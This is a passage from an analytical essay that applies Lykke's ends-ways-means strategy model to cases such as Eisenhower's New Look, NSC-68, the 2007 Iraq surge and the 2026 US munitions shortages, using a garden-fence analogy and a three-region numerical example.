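The 2025 strategy announced that the days when the Middle East dominated American planning were "thankfully over". By March 2026 the United States was at war with Iran. In August James Lindsay wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Munitions Crisis* (2026) that the Pentagon had moved weapons from Asia and Europe to refill its stocks in the Middle East. President Trump had reportedly called off a major attack in July because of a shortage of missile interceptors. In November *US missile shortages create a range problem, report shows* (Fletcher, 2026) described a CSIS warning that the war had strained the missile stocks the country would need in a conflict with China.

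The strategies never gave up the relevant ends. The White House had kept the Strait of Hormuz on its list, and the Department of War had repeated that Iran would not get a nuclear weapon. The planned reduction in the Middle East was therefore smaller than the language about it suggested. The means a government needs depend on what it does. If it keeps fighting for an end that it has demoted in a document, the demotion saves nothing, and the weapons come out of the stocks meant for its first priorities.

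It is less clear how much damage this did. Brookings' *Why lower munitions stocks won't undercut deterrence of China* called the shortages worrying but judged them highly unlikely to make deterrence between great powers fail.

Europe may be the reverse case, an end that the government lowered in practice but said little about. Tucker (2026), in *Pentagon update on National Defense Strategy cites progress, omits key threats*, reported in September that the Pentagon's update to Congress on the defence strategy obscured both the depleted arsenals and a quiet retreat from European defence. Whether forces have moved is a better test than either document's wording. When Hitler postponed the invasion of Britain, the troops and aircraft went elsewhere, which showed that the delay was real.

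A reduction in ends can also be real but temporary. A Carnegie Endowment analysis (2026) suggested that officials who had not helped draft the 2025 strategy would feel little attachment to it, and that a crisis over Taiwan could soon return competition with China to the centre of American policy.

### Ends that other people set

Planners often lack the authority to scale back the ends. Under the doctrine of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a military strategy has to pursue the goals that political leaders set, and officers have to accept that those goals come out of a chaotic political process. The Department of War faced this limit with its own strategy, which by law should support the president's. CSIS's analysts thought the department was reluctant to take a position on anything before the president did. If its planners had concluded that some of the White House's ends exceeded the available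 means, they could have reported the gap, as Lykke insisted officers must, but they couldn't have closed it by dropping an end.

The doctrine offers a way to decide what to cut by sorting national interests into vital ones, which people would die for; important ones, which they would fight for; and peripheral ones, which they would only fund. Dropping the peripheral interests first is the obvious course, but it may not free many troops, because an end that a country was willing only to fund, such as a small peacekeeping mission, may not use many. Cutting a dozen of these ends can leave most of the shortfall in place, and leaders then have to choose among ends they care about.

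### Threshold ends

Some ends, called threshold ends, are worth little unless they are fully achieved, so lowering the standard can destroy their value. The couple's $600 buys two-thirds of a wooden fence around the garden, but a dog can still get out through the gap.

When each end requires a minimum level of means, dropping one end can work better than trimming all of them. Suppose an army has 60 units to defend three regions, and an invader can overrun any garrison of fewer than 30. The army can hold two regions if it abandons the third, but it loses all three if it spreads its units evenly, with 20 in each. Dropping an end looks harsher, though, and politicians may find an even cut easier to justify.

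The three regions might also form a single threshold end. If they surround the capital and an invader can take it by getting through any one of them, holding two is no better than holding none.

It can be hard to tell whether an end has a threshold until someone says exactly what it is for. The existing American missile defence system, based in Alaska, is meant to stop a limited attack by a country such as North Korea, and was never meant for a full attack by Russia or China. That lower standard is useful because a small arsenal is a separate danger that a modest system might deal with. The White House now says that no adversary should be able to hold America at risk. Against a large arsenal, a system that stopped half the warheads could save millions of lives and still fall far short of that end. Outside estimates of Golden Dome's cost over two decades, collected by CSIS, range from $252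 billion to $3.6 trillion, depending on how ambitious the system is.

Sometimes a planner can keep the threshold and scale back something else. The couple could fully enclose a third of the garden. The dog would be just as safe but have less room to run, which they may not mind much. Or they could delay by asking the breeder to keep the dog another month while they save $300. If the breeder refuses and the dog needs the whole garden, scaling back won't help, and they will have to build a different fence or find more money.

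## Changing the ways

A new way closes a shortfall by achieving the same result with fewer means. The couple could choose the $500 wire fence, which they can afford without giving up any of the garden. An army might substitute fortifications for soldiers, and an AI company might hope to substitute automated safety research for human researchers.

In the three-region example, the generals plan to fortify the mountain passes, which they expect to cut each garrison from 30 units to 20. That is exactly as many as an army of 60 can supply. The exact match should worry the government, because the plan will show no shortfall even if the generals' estimate is wrong. If a fortified garrison really needs 22 units, the army is 6 short. If fortification saves only half as much as the generals hope, each garrison needs 25 units and the army is 15 short.

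Politicians have good reasons to like this remedy. Giving up a region angers the people who live there, and raising 30 more units costs money. Changing "30" to "20" in a plan costs nothing, and the only person it might upset is the officer who has to hold the pass.

### The New Look

President Dwight Eisenhower made the best-known American attempt at this remedy in 1953. His defence policy, known as the New Look, relied on the threat of nuclear weapons instead of large conventional forces. According to the Claremont Review of Books' *A New Look at the New Look*, Eisenhower wanted a defence that the country could sustain for the "long haul", and he thought that trying to prepare for every contingency made military spending run out of control. His National Security Council defined the basic problem as meeting the Soviet threat without seriously weakening the American economy, which made the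 budget nearly fixed.

*The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy, 1953-1954* (Watson, 1998), the official history, shows how closely the strategy followed the budget. In October 1953 the Joint Chiefs proposed a modest expansion of all three services. The resulting budget for fiscal year 1955 came to $43 billion, against a target of $40 billion. The problem, as Watson puts it, was "to find a military strategy that would justify smaller forces". Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman, told the Council that the chiefs could not conscientiously propose smaller forces under existing conditions, but might be able to if the Council let them assume that the United States would use nuclear weapons immediately in any war. They could then plan for one kind of war instead of several, and the added firepower would justify fewer troops.

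Three days later the Secretary of Defense, Charles Wilson, gave the chiefs that assumption and asked for a force of 2.5 to 3 million people, down from about 3.5 million. A committee of officers then worked out the means. It took the government's expected revenue for fiscal year 1957 and subtracted civilian programmes, atomic energy and foreign military aid, which left $33.8 billion for the armed forces.

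The ends shrank much less. The Council's policy paper, NSC 162/2, still listed places where an attack would automatically bring the United States into a war: the NATO countries, West Germany, Berlin, Japan, the Philippines, Australia, New Zealand, the Latin American republics and South Korea. The plan for defending them changed. The United States would threaten massive retaliation with its bombers, rely on allies to supply most of the ground troops for their own defence, and keep a mobile reserve at home.

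The Army bore most of the cuts, as Watson's figures for the number of people in each service show:

| Service | December 1952 | June 1956 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army | 1,533,815 | 1,025,778 | −33% |
| Navy | 794,440 | 669,925 | −16% |
| Marine Corps | 249,219 | 200,780 | −19% |
| Air Force | 977,593 | 909,958 | −7% |
| Total | 3,555,067 | 2,806,441 | −21% |

The overall cost of defence fell by 20 to 25% between fiscal years 1953 and 1956. Over roughly the same period, the number of Air Force wings, the service's main combat formations, grew by almost half.

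Some of the saving came from the end of the Korean War in July 1953, which would have reduced the requirement under any strategy, though Watson doubts that it could have justified cuts this large. Some also depended on means the United States did not control. The Army's members of the committee accepted a cut from 20 divisions to 14 only on the assumption that Japan would have eight divisions by 1957 and that American troops could leave the Far East. They protested that the budget ceiling forced the committee into overly optimistic assumptions and unacceptable risks, but the other services' members found the risks acceptable. Since the Army stood to lose the most people, institutional interest may explain this disagreement as well as strategy does.

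### Few options between inaction and nuclear war

Suppose the three-region government replaced its garrisons with bombers and threatened to destroy the invader's capital if a single soldier crossed the border. The requirement might fall from 90 units to 15, and the threat might well deter a full invasion. But if the invader occupied only one border village, the government would have no nearby garrison from which to send a battalion, and would have to either destroy the capital or do nothing.

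The New Look created the same danger. In his 1982 book *Strategies of Containment*, the Cold War historian John Lewis Gaddis classed it as "asymmetrical" containment, in which leaders respond to an adversary at times and places of their own choosing instead of matching each move where it occurs. This lets them keep the initiative, and it suits a country that believes its means are limited. But in a later essay for the Hoover Institution, Gaddis identified two weaknesses. A place that looks peripheral can suddenly become vital, as South Korea did in 1950, and leaders can be left to choose between escalating and doing nothing. Eisenhower's government had other instruments, including alliances, psychological warfare and covert action, but few of them would stop an army that had already crossed a border.

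*The General and the President* (Hackett, 1989) recounts that General Matthew Ridgway, the Army's chief of staff, thought massive retaliation both militarily unsound and immoral. Eisenhower also saw part of the problem, telling Congress in January 1955 that preparing for only one kind of warfare invites an enemy to choose another. The mobile reserve was supposed to address this, but two months later the Joint Chiefs reported that it did not yet exist and that the Army and Navy were still overextended. The budget had mostly emphasized retaliatory air power and the air defence of North America. Watson notes that strategic air power was effectively useless in conflicts such as Indochina, where France lost its war against communist-led forces in 1954.

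The New Look therefore probably closed the shortfall for a general war and widened it for small ones. A single figure for the shortfall would have hidden this, because the planners lowered the requirement partly by leaving out the wars that bombers couldn't fight.

President John F. Kennedy tried to restore the missing options with "flexible response", the capacity to answer aggression at whatever level it occurred. The idea had a precedent in NSC-68, a 1950 policy paper that treated American means as expandable. Gaddis argues that flexible response had the opposite fault. In Vietnam the United States would neither escalate far enough to win nor withdraw, so it got stuck in a war whose nature and extent the enemy controlled.

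Gaddis later warned that he had meant his categories to describe particular administrations, not to serve as a general theory. Ronald Reagan didn't fit them, because he spent heavily and also kept the initiative. The historical record therefore doesn't establish that a cheaper way always reduces a country's options, but it does give planners reason to ask which options a cheaper way removes.

### The dispute over Vietnam

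The Vietnam War also led to a long argument about whether the Army had chosen the wrong way. The American end was an independent, non-communist South Vietnam. In his 1982 book *On Strategy*, Harry Summers, an army colonel at the War College, argued that counterinsurgency was the wrong way to achieve it. He thought the guerrillas in the South screened the main threat, North Vietnam's regular army. He said American troops wore themselves out fighting the guerrillas, which was South Vietnam's job. In his view, the Americans should have sealed off the battlefield by holding a line south of the border with the North and extending it west across Laos.

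The way the war ended supports Summers. South Vietnam fell in 1975 to regular divisions with tanks and artillery.

Andrew Krepinevich, an army officer, reached the opposite conclusion in *The Army and Vietnam* (1986). He argued that the Army failed because it was too conventional and had hardly tried counterinsurgency. It had fought much as it planned to fight in Europe, using large units and heavy firepower to hunt the enemy's main forces, and had neglected the slower work of protecting villages.

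Summers and Krepinevich disagreed about which way the Army had used, as well as which way would have worked. The final offensive is good evidence about who the most dangerous enemy was in 1975, but weaker evidence about 1965, when a largely southern insurgency had already brought the government close to collapse. It also doesn't show whether a line across Laos would have held, or how many divisions it would have required and for how many years. If two informed officers could disagree this much after the war, a planner choosing a way beforehand can't expect certainty.

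### The saving depends on a causal claim

A government can check that it has dropped a region by seeing whether the troops have left, and that it has added means by counting the new units. To check a new way, it has to know what effect that way will have. The generals claim that 20 units behind fortifications will stop an army that would otherwise take 30 to stop, and the government cannot confirm this by counting units.

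Deterrence is even harder to check, because no one can observe the attacks it prevents. The Soviet army did not invade western Europe in the 1950s, but that would be true whether the threat of massive retaliation deterred it or Soviet leaders never intended to invade.

Jeffrey Meiser, a political scientist, thinks most strategic risk comes from the ways. In *Bringing a Method to the Strategy Madness* (2024), he rejects the view that risk is a mismatch between goals and resources, and argues that strategists usually go wrong by expecting an action to cause a result that it doesn't cause. Sometimes they lack the resources to carry out the action in full, but often they carry it out and the result does not follow. He therefore defines a strategy as a "theory of success", an explanation of how and why certain actions will cause the outcome the strategist wants.

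Meiser and Nath, in *The Strategy Delusion*, propose checking whether such a theory makes sense on its own terms and whether it fits what people already know. They tried this on the Trump administration's 2017 National Security Strategy and found an unstated theory that military superiority produces security. The United States already had the world's strongest armed forces, yet the administration believed the country was losing ground to its competitors. Meiser and Nath asked why a bigger lead should succeed where the existing one had not. A feasibility test would not have raised that question, because it checks only whether the country could afford the bigger lead.

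Meiser also wants strategists to write a "theory of failure" before they act, describing how their actions might achieve less than they hope or produce a different result. His example is the American withdrawal from Afghanistan in 2021. The Biden administration expected a rapid withdrawal to limit American casualties without immediately destabilising the country. A theory of failure would have been that the speed of the withdrawal would itself make the Afghan forces collapse. Meiser argues that if officials had written this down, they could have considered slowing the withdrawal, supporting the Afghan forces for longer, or leaving even faster. He had the benefit of hindsight in choosing this failure from the many that somebody could have listed, but it was hardly an obscure possibility.

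Frank Hoffman, of the National Defense University, agrees with Meiser that strategists too often leave the causal claim unstated. In *The Missing Element in Crafting National Strategy*, Hoffman (2020) describes a strategic concept as an untested hypothesis and judges the New Look on that basis. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles had promised that the policy would deliver "more basic security at less cost", but Hoffman found its link between cause and effect unclear, if not flawed. He also thinks Meiser overcorrects, because someone still has to find the resources for even the cleverest way.

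Causal error can be a source of mismatch, though Meiser presents it as an alternative to mismatch. The generals' figure of 20 units per region is a causal claim, and it was a guess. If it is wrong, the army has a shortfall that nobody has noticed, even though the subtraction was correct. Meiser's argument is strongest where the way would fail at any scale, as with the knee-high fence, because a planner who called that a shortage would look for the wrong remedy.

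### What the model was for

Defenders of Lykke's model reply that nobody should expect it to supply the idea. Whitt (2017) was answering M. L. Cavanaugh, the Modern War Institute writer whose senior officer had wanted a clearer ends, ways and means analysis. Cavanaugh later called for an end to the model's "tyranny". Whitt accepted many of the criticisms but thought Cavanaugh expected too much of the model. He argued that it gives people planning together a common starting point and doesn't prevent them from using other approaches. He added that strategists who fail to keep ends, ways and means apart are the ones likely to list desirable outcomes next to available resources and skip the mechanism that should connect them. On this view, "What is your way?" is a useful question even though the model doesn't supply the answer.

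Cavanaugh's position is fairly close to this. According to the Modern War Institute, he would keep the model for planning, to check whether the means are sufficient for the end, but look elsewhere for the logic of the strategy.

The defence is fair to Lykke, who offered his three terms as questions, but questions can still take attention away from better ones. In Modern War Institute's *Channeling the Legacy of Kennan*, a strategy teacher recalls spending most of the class's time on the details of gaps between ends and means, believing that good details made a good strategy. The teacher still values that work but now puts more weight on diagnosing the problem and finding a theory of success. Modern War Institute's *Beyond Ends, Ways, and Means* similarly argues that although planners could in theory deal with causes under ways, in practice they use the framework through a budget process,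 which deals in quantities.

Abandoning the balance has its own risks, because a strategy without a budget is no safer than one without a theory of success. Mezzell and Hutto (2021), in *JDN 2-19*, compared successive American doctrine notes on strategy and warned that recent changes could sacrifice the integration of means and ends to "organizational impulse".

### Testing a new way

A planner can't prove in advance that a new way will work, but can tell a real change from wishful thinking. The first step is to ask how the change would produce the result. "We will defend the regions more efficiently" gives no mechanism, while "The passes are too narrow for an attacker to use more than one column at a time" gives one that a sceptic can check by looking for another road on the map. The New Look had a clear mechanism for deterring an invasion of western Europe, fear of nuclear destruction,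 but a much less clear one for stopping guerrillas in Indochina.

The plan should also name a sign of failure that would appear early enough for the planner to act on it. NSC 162/2 included a good one. Its conclusions held only while a surprise Soviet attack could not neutralise the American retaliatory force, and the Council required regular reports on whether that was still true. But this warning covered only one kind of failure, and small wars could have gone badly while the bombers remained safe. The generals guarding the mountain passes could use an exercise to test whether a mock attacker can break through a garrison of 20, which would let them discover the weakness before a real attack.

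Finally, planners need to estimate everything the new way requires, including what it takes to make the change and anything other people must contribute. If maintaining the fortifications occupies 2 units in each region, the requirement is 66 units and the army is 6 short before anyone attacks. In 1953 the Army's officers priced their proposed force at $34.235 billion, but that figure left out the eight Japanese divisions they were counting on.

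The couple's wire fence can be examined the same way. It works because the dog can't jump it or push through it, and fresh earth along the bottom would be an early sign that the dog was digging under it. Burying the lower edge of the wire would prevent that. If this costs another $150, the fence comes to $650, which is $50 more than the couple have.

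## Adding means or accepting the risk

The couple are $50 short of a wire fence that the dog can't dig under, and the simplest remedy is to find another $50. Adding means doesn't change the end or the way, so they don't have to give up part of the garden or trust a new design. But somebody has to supply the means, and that person may refuse or take too long.

Most added means come from five sources:

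| Source | Who must agree | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| New spending | The legislature and, eventually, the taxpayers | Months to pass a budget, then years to train people and build equipment |
| Reallocation | Whoever has authority over both the giver and the receiver | Days or weeks if the forces already exist |
| Borrowing | Lenders and usually the legislature | Days or months to get the money, then years if it has to buy ships |
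| Allies | A foreign government and often its parliament | Weeks for forces they have, years for forces they must build |
| Time | Whoever set the deadline, which may be the enemy | As long as the delay lasts |

Reallocation is usually the fastest way to add means, but it moves the shortfall somewhere else. In 2007 the US Army found some of its extra troops for Iraq by lengthening soldiers' tours from 12 months to 15, which shifted the burden to soldiers and their families. Borrowing moves the shortfall into the future. Allies can provide a great deal when they see the cause as their own, as in the 1991 Gulf War, when other governments paid most of the US costs.

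Means can also come from desperate sources. *Risk Management in Theatre Strategic and Operational Planning* gives two examples from the Second World War. Japan consumed its "seed capital", the assets it needed for future production, and the German army on the Eastern Front took supplies from the country it had invaded. Seed capital runs out, and seizing supplies works only while the army holds the territory and is willing to let the people there go hungry.

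### Means in hand and means hoped for

Lykke recognised that a strategy for near-term operations has to rely on means that the planner already controls, while a long-range strategy can include means that others still have to supply. Problems arise when a government acts on a long-range strategy as if the forces it calls for already existed.

American doctrine makes this mistake easy. The Joint Chiefs of Staff test a strategy's feasibility by asking whether enough means are "available (or attainable)". A strategy that needs 90 units passes if the army has all 90, but it might also pass if the army has 60 and a promise of 30 more.

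A plan that relies on means hoped for carries two risks. It may fail even if the means arrive, and the means may not arrive. Suppose the three-region government has an 80% chance of holding all three regions with 90 units but only a 20% chance with 60. If parliament is as likely as not to fund the extra 30, the overall chance of success is:

(0.5 × 80%) + (0.5 × 20%) = 50%

A planner who reports 80% has treated the vote as already won.

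The army can make matters worse while it waits for more units. If it spreads its 60 units over all three regions and leaves room in the barracks for the rest, the government could lose all three regions to an early invasion. So planners need to calculate the shortfall twice, once against the means they have and once against the means they hope to get, and decide where the troops should go if the extra units never arrive.

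### NSC-68 and the Korean War

The rearmament of the early 1950s began as a plan of this kind. In April 1950 officials led by Paul Nitze, the State Department's head of policy planning, gave President Harry Truman the paper known as NSC-68. The Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb the previous August, and NSC-68 estimated that by 1954 the Soviets would have enough bombs to do the United States serious damage. It called for the country and its allies to rearm before then. It argued that a growing economy could pay for this without lowering living standards, since Americans had devoted a far larger share of their output to defence during the Second World War.

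NSC-68 contained no cost estimate. Nitze privately estimated about $40 billion a year, but Secretary of State Dean Acheson kept the figure out. Truman was trying to hold the defence budget for fiscal year 1951 to $13.5 billion. Instead of approving NSC-68 that spring, he asked what it would cost.

North Korea invaded South Korea on 25 June. Truman approved the paper's conclusions in September, and by the end of the fiscal year Congress had authorised $48.2 billion for defence. By Gaddis's calculation in *Strategies of Containment*, that was 257% more than Truman had first requested. Actual spending rose more slowly, as the Office of Management and Budget's historical tables show:

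| Fiscal year, ending 30 June | Defence spending |
|---|---|
| 1950 | $13.7 billion |
| 1951 | $23.6 billion |
| 1952 | $46.1 billion |
| 1953 | $52.8 billion |

Even in wartime, with Congress willing to pay, annual spending took about two years to approach the amount Congress had authorised in the first year, because factories had to convert and recruits had to train.

The soldiers who fought in July 1950 therefore had to use the means already available. The first American ground unit to meet the North Koreans, Task Force Smith, had about 540 men and few weapons that could stop a tank, and the North Koreans broke through its position in a day. NSC-68 had aimed at readiness by 1954, but the war began about ten weeks after Truman received the paper.

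Acheson later doubted that the build-up would have happened without the attack. Much of the new money went to things other than Korea, including four more divisions for Europe, more bombers and more nuclear weapons, so it helped that officials had a wider plan ready. But Nitze's group could not have known that an invasion would lead to the budget they wanted. Without one, the country might well have been pursuing NSC-68's ends on Truman's $13.5 billion budget. The war also used up some of the means it made available, because the United States now had to fight in Korea as well as rearm.

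The higher level of spending lasted only until the Korean War ended and Eisenhower brought in the New Look.

### The surge in Iraq

On 10 January 2007, President George W. Bush announced that about 30,000 more American soldiers would go to Iraq, a reinforcement known as the surge. American military deaths there fell from 126 in May to 23 in December, and civilian deaths fell from more than 1,700 a month to about 500. Many people concluded that the extra troops had worked.

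*Testing the Surge* (Biddle, Friedman and Shapiro, 2012) compared that explanation with three others. When the extra troops came, General David Petraeus also changed how soldiers were used, moving them from large fortified bases into small posts among the population, where they patrolled on foot and protected civilians. At about the same time, in a movement called the Anbar Awakening, Sunni tribes and insurgents broke with al-Qaida in Iraq and made local ceasefires with the Americans. The United States paid these "Sons of Iraq" $300 per fighter per month, and they numbered 100,000 by the end of 2007. So the fall in violence might have come from the surge, the Awakening or the two together. It might also have come from sectarian cleansing, if Sunni and Shia militias had finished driving each other out of mixed neighbourhoods and had nobody left there to attack.

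The reinforcement was small for the size of the war. In December 2006 there were about 155,000 foreign troops in Iraq and 323,000 Iraqi soldiers and police. The surge added 30,000 Americans, and the Iraqi forces grew by another 37,000 by September 2007, a combined increase of less than 15%. The US military's counterinsurgency manual called for 20 troops per 1,000 civilians, or about 600,000 for Iraq. If every Iraqi policeman is counted as a soldier, the shortfall fell from 122,000 to 55,000. That count is generous, because a commission reporting to Congress found that the Iraqi police couldn't protect neighbourhoods. Biddle and colleagues noted that the manual's ratio is questionable.

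They analyzed 193,264 military records of violent incidents between February 2004 and December 2008 and interviewed 70 coalition officers who had served in Iraq. They used the interviews to work out when the Sons of Iraq formed in each of 38 areas. They then measured how fast violence was changing in each area, as a percentage of the area's worst month, during the three months before that date and the three months after.

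On average, violence fell by 2.5 percentage points a month before the Sons of Iraq formed and by 5.8 points a month afterwards. The trend improved in 24 of the 38 areas. In half of the areas, violence was still rising when the Sons of Iraq formed, and it then began to fall in all of them. Evidence from only three areas clearly supported the view that the surge would have been enough without the Sons of Iraq. Biddle and colleagues estimated that, at the earlier rate of decline, violence would still have been at its mid-2006 level in July 2008, when the last surge brigade left.

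The Awakening probably couldn't have succeeded without the surge either. Sunni groups had tried to change sides at least four times between 2004 and 2006, and each attempt failed. When the Albu Nimr tribe tried in 2004, the Americans could spare only a dozen Special Forces soldiers to work with it, and al-Qaida killed many of the tribesmen. In the winter of 2005–06, al-Qaida bombed a recruitment drive by the Anbar People's Council, killing 70 people, and murdered almost half of the council's founding elders. The Sons of Iraq faced similar attacks in 2007, but by then American troops were close enough to help. In return, the former insurgents could tell those troops where al-Qaida's fighters, safe houses and bombs were.

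Cleansing fits the evidence less well. Much of the violence was in Anbar, a province with almost no Shia to drive out. In Baghdad, Shia militias that had emptied a mixed neighbourhood went on to attack the Sunni one next to it.

The before-and-after comparison has no control group. Violence was falling across Iraq from May 2007, so many areas would probably have improved whether or not the Sons of Iraq had formed there, especially areas where violence had been rising, since a rise has to end at some point. Biddle and colleagues got similar results using periods from one month to twelve, but changing the period doesn't remove a national trend. *Revisiting the 2007 Surge in Iraq*, by Minkov and Tikuisis, used the same kind of incident records and found that violence had generally peaked before the surge. If this is right, the extra troops deserve less credit. The four earlier failures are still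 good evidence that the tribes needed protection, because they don't depend on the trend in violence.

### Added means can change the ways

In the simple version of the three-region example, every extra unit reduces the shortfall by one. The surge suggests that this is sometimes badly wrong. Suppose that local militias worth 20 units would join the army, but only if it could first send 10 more units to protect their villages. The army has 60 units and needs 90:

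| Units added | Militia units that join | Total | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| 5 | 0 | 65 | 25 |
| 9 | 0 | 69 | 21 |
| 10 | 20 | 90 | 0 |

The first nine units together reduce the shortfall by nine, and the tenth reduces it by 21. A government that stopped at nine might conclude that reinforcement had failed, when one more unit would have made it work.

A government that copies this success can overestimate what it will gain. If no militia wants to change sides, ten more units add to the government's strength without reducing the enemy's. Biddle and colleagues warned against expecting Iraq's results in Afghanistan, where American-backed programmes armed villagers to defend themselves. Many of the Sons of Iraq had been insurgents, so recruiting them removed enemies as well as adding allies. The Afghan villagers had less training, and they faced a Taliban still at full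 strength.

In Iraq, the new means also made a new way possible. Commanders had tried Petraeus's methods in a few places before 2007, but they lacked the troops and the orders to use them everywhere. It is hard to tell which remedy worked, because the United States changed means and ways at the same time, and the Sunni tribes then changed the problem it faced.

### Mission creep

Added means can also change the ends. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that goals tend to expand as resources grow, as confidence rises and as the enemy looks weaker. The United States entered the Korean War, for example, to restore South Korea. In September 1950, after the landing at Inchon broke the North Korean army, General Douglas MacArthur had more force than that end required. Truman authorised him to go north, and the end became a unified Korea. China then entered the war, which ended three years later with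 the two sides close to where they had started.

Truman made that decision himself, but mission creep is often less deliberate. Adam Siegel, a defence analyst quoted in *Risk Management in Theatre Strategic and Operational Planning*, described a "mission shift" in which forces take on tasks outside their original orders and those tasks lead to a larger mission. For example, a commander with idle engineers might sensibly repair a broken water supply, and then have to guard the pipes. The army would then be running a city's water system without anyone in the capital having decided that it should, and withdrawing would do visible harm.

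Suppose the three-region government raises 40 units instead of 30, giving it 100 units and a surplus of 10. It uses the surplus to guard a port in a neighbouring country. The neighbour then asks for protection against invasion, which takes 30 units. If the government agrees, it needs 120 units and has 100, a shortfall of 20.

Keeping means scarce is a weak remedy because it leaves nothing for emergencies. It is better to require whoever approved the original end to approve any addition to it, with a new estimate of the means required. This rule wouldn't have stopped Truman in 1950, but it would catch additions like the water pipes.

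### Accepting the risk

If a government can't or won't change the ends, ways or means, it can go ahead despite the shortfall, and this is often reasonable. Removing the last part of a gap may take more resources than the loss it would prevent justifies, and a government that waits until every gap has closed may never act. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say that living with risk is part of the strategist's business, and that describing a risk's character and extent is one of the first steps in reducing its impact.

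A government that accepts a risk states it instead of ignoring the shortfall. "We will defend all three regions" leaves the risk unstated. A government that had accepted it would write something like this: "We are 30 units short. We will garrison two regions fully. If an enemy invades the third, we expect to lose its port and need four months to retake it. The prime minister has approved this and will review it in six months." The army has 60 units in both cases, but with the second statement, people in the third region can prepare, a minister can object, and the next prime minister can see what the last one decided.

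The risk also needs an owner who has the authority to accept it and will have to answer for the result. A planner shouldn't accept it by choosing an optimistically low estimate of the required means, although governments probably accept many risks this way.

The American military came fairly close to stating a risk in 1999, during the air war over Kosovo. The two-war standard of 1993 still applied. The Joint Chiefs chairman's readiness review considered a war breaking out in Korea during the Kosovo operation and rated the risk there as moderate, which meant that American forces would still win but might take longer to begin a counteroffensive and lose more people meanwhile. It rated the risk in a further major war as high. Commanders moved some units in north-east Asia and put others on shorter notice. The Pentagon later told Congress that it couldn't have kept up the Kosovo campaign and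 fought two major wars as well.

Congress would have learned very little from the word "moderate" alone. A politician can accept or refuse a risk described as "later and with more casualties," although the soldiers in Korea might have judged it differently.

Stating a risk can also do harm. If the government announces that it can't hold the third region, the invader will hear it. That is a good reason to keep the details secret, but the ministers who have to decide still need to know them, and secrecy can easily end up hiding the gap from them too.

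### Cutting commitments, spending more or running the risk

Brands and Edelman (2017) argued in *Avoiding a Strategy of Bluff* that the United States had drifted into this position and was "careening toward strategic insolvency". According to the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), which published the report, inflation-adjusted defence spending fell from $768 billion in 2010 to $595 billion in 2015, a cut of about 23% and the fastest in percentage terms since the Korean War. The country kept its commitments while China, Russia, Iran and North Korea became more dangerous.

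Brands and Edelman saw three options for the United States: reduce its commitments, accept more risk or expand its forces. They thought that cutting commitments would unsettle the allies and regions that depended on American protection. Accepting more risk meant betting that nobody would test the weakest promises, or relying on dangerous substitutes such as threats of nuclear escalation. If a rival did test a promise, the United States might be unable to keep it, or able to keep it only with unacceptable losses. Even without a war, they expected rivals who noticed the gap between commitments and forces to grow bolder, and American diplomacy to carry less weight. They therefore recommended a large and sustained build-up.

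Their warning about bluff is persuasive, but their case for spending is weaker because it depends on how much harm cutting commitments would do. MacDonald and Parent's study of declining powers suggests that states usually survive cutting back. The case also depends on which commitment is cut. Giving up a small peacekeeping mission and giving up the defence of Japan are both retrenchment, but an argument against the second gives little reason to keep the first.

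The build-up was also a hoped-for means, because Brands and Edelman could recommend it but Congress had to vote for it every year. Until the forces existed, the United States would be running the risk that Brands and Edelman had advised against.

Seven years later the Commission on the National Defense Strategy, whose members Congress had appointed, reached a similar conclusion in its 2024 report. It judged the threats to the United States the most serious since 1945, including the potential for a major war in the near term, and found the country unprepared for one. It called for forces that could, alongside allies, deal with simultaneous conflicts in Asia, Europe and the Middle East, which enlarged the end as well as the means. Edelman was the commission's vice-chair, so the two reports aren't independent, although the commission was bipartisan and unanimous.

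The commission was more specific about who would have to pay. It called for putting spending on a path towards a national effort like that of the Cold War, and said that higher taxes and changes to benefit programmes such as Social Security and Medicare should accompany it. This makes it harder to win support for the proposal, but voters can judge it more easily because they can weigh the higher taxes against the danger.

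The commissioners also thought that the American public was largely unaware of the dangers or the cost of preparing for them. Officials and defence analysts had argued about the gap for years, but no one had put the choice to most of the people who would have to pay to close it or live with the consequences if it stayed open.

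## When an opponent responds

Lykke's stool represents ends, ways and means, but not the opponent. In the three-region example, each garrison needs 30 units because of the army that might attack it. If that army recruits more soldiers, the requirement rises and the stool tilts, even though the government has not changed its ends, ways or means.

The invader may recruit those soldiers because the government has just raised 30 units of its own. The required means then depend partly on the remedy. Unlike a carpenter lengthening one leg of a stool, a government that adds units, fortifies a pass or gives up a region can't count on everything else staying the same, because an opponent who wants its plan to fail is watching. Even if the planners measure the shortfall correctly and close it, their remedy may give the invader a reason to reopen it.

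### Fitting means to ends and contending with an enemy

In *Western strategy's two logics*, Milevski (2019) distinguishes two kinds of reasoning that a strategist needs. "Instrumentality" is fitting means to ends, and "adversariality" is contending with an enemy who resists. Both come from Clausewitz's definition of war as an act of violence to impose our will on the enemy, which includes a purpose and an opponent. A strategist who thinks only about means and ends may pick a plausible tool without knowing whether it will work against resistance, and one who thinks only about the enemy may fight well without achieving any purpose.

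American forces in Vietnam fought well but did not achieve their country's aims. *Teaching Strategy* (Marcella, 2010), a collection of essays, includes an exchange from April 1975, days before Saigon fell. Harry Summers, who later wrote *On Strategy*, told a North Vietnamese colonel named Tu that the North Vietnamese had never defeated the Americans on the battlefield. Tu replied, "That may be so, but it is also irrelevant."

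Milevski thinks the ends, ways and means model handles instrumentality better than other theories do, but that it "says nothing about the adversarial logic of strategy". Risk is the only part of the model that could account for the enemy, and Lykke never tied risk to what an enemy does. In his model, a storm that sinks the ships carrying the rapid deployment force to the Gulf creates the same imbalance as a submarine that sinks them, even though the submarine's captain can then look for the next convoy.

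Antulio Echevarria, a strategy scholar whom Milevski quotes, says that people need a strategy when they face a rival and otherwise need only a plan. By this test, the couple with the garden need only a plan, because their dog may dig under the fence but won't plan around their budget.

Milevski is milder than many of the model's critics. He thinks most of the complaints apply to people who use it without the background knowledge that Lykke took for granted. Lykke taught experienced officers, who presumably already knew to take the enemy into account. This is a fair defence of Lykke, but it is less help to a reader who learns the model without that experience.

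### Lykke's balance and Schelling's exploitation

In a chapter of Marcella's collection, Thomaz Guedes da Costa contrasts "Lykke's Balance" with "Schelling's Exploitation". Thomas Schelling, an economist whose books shaped American thinking about nuclear deterrence, called a situation strategic when each side's best course depends on what it expects the other to do. He was less interested in applying force efficiently than in using threats, promises and commitments to exploit the possibility of force.

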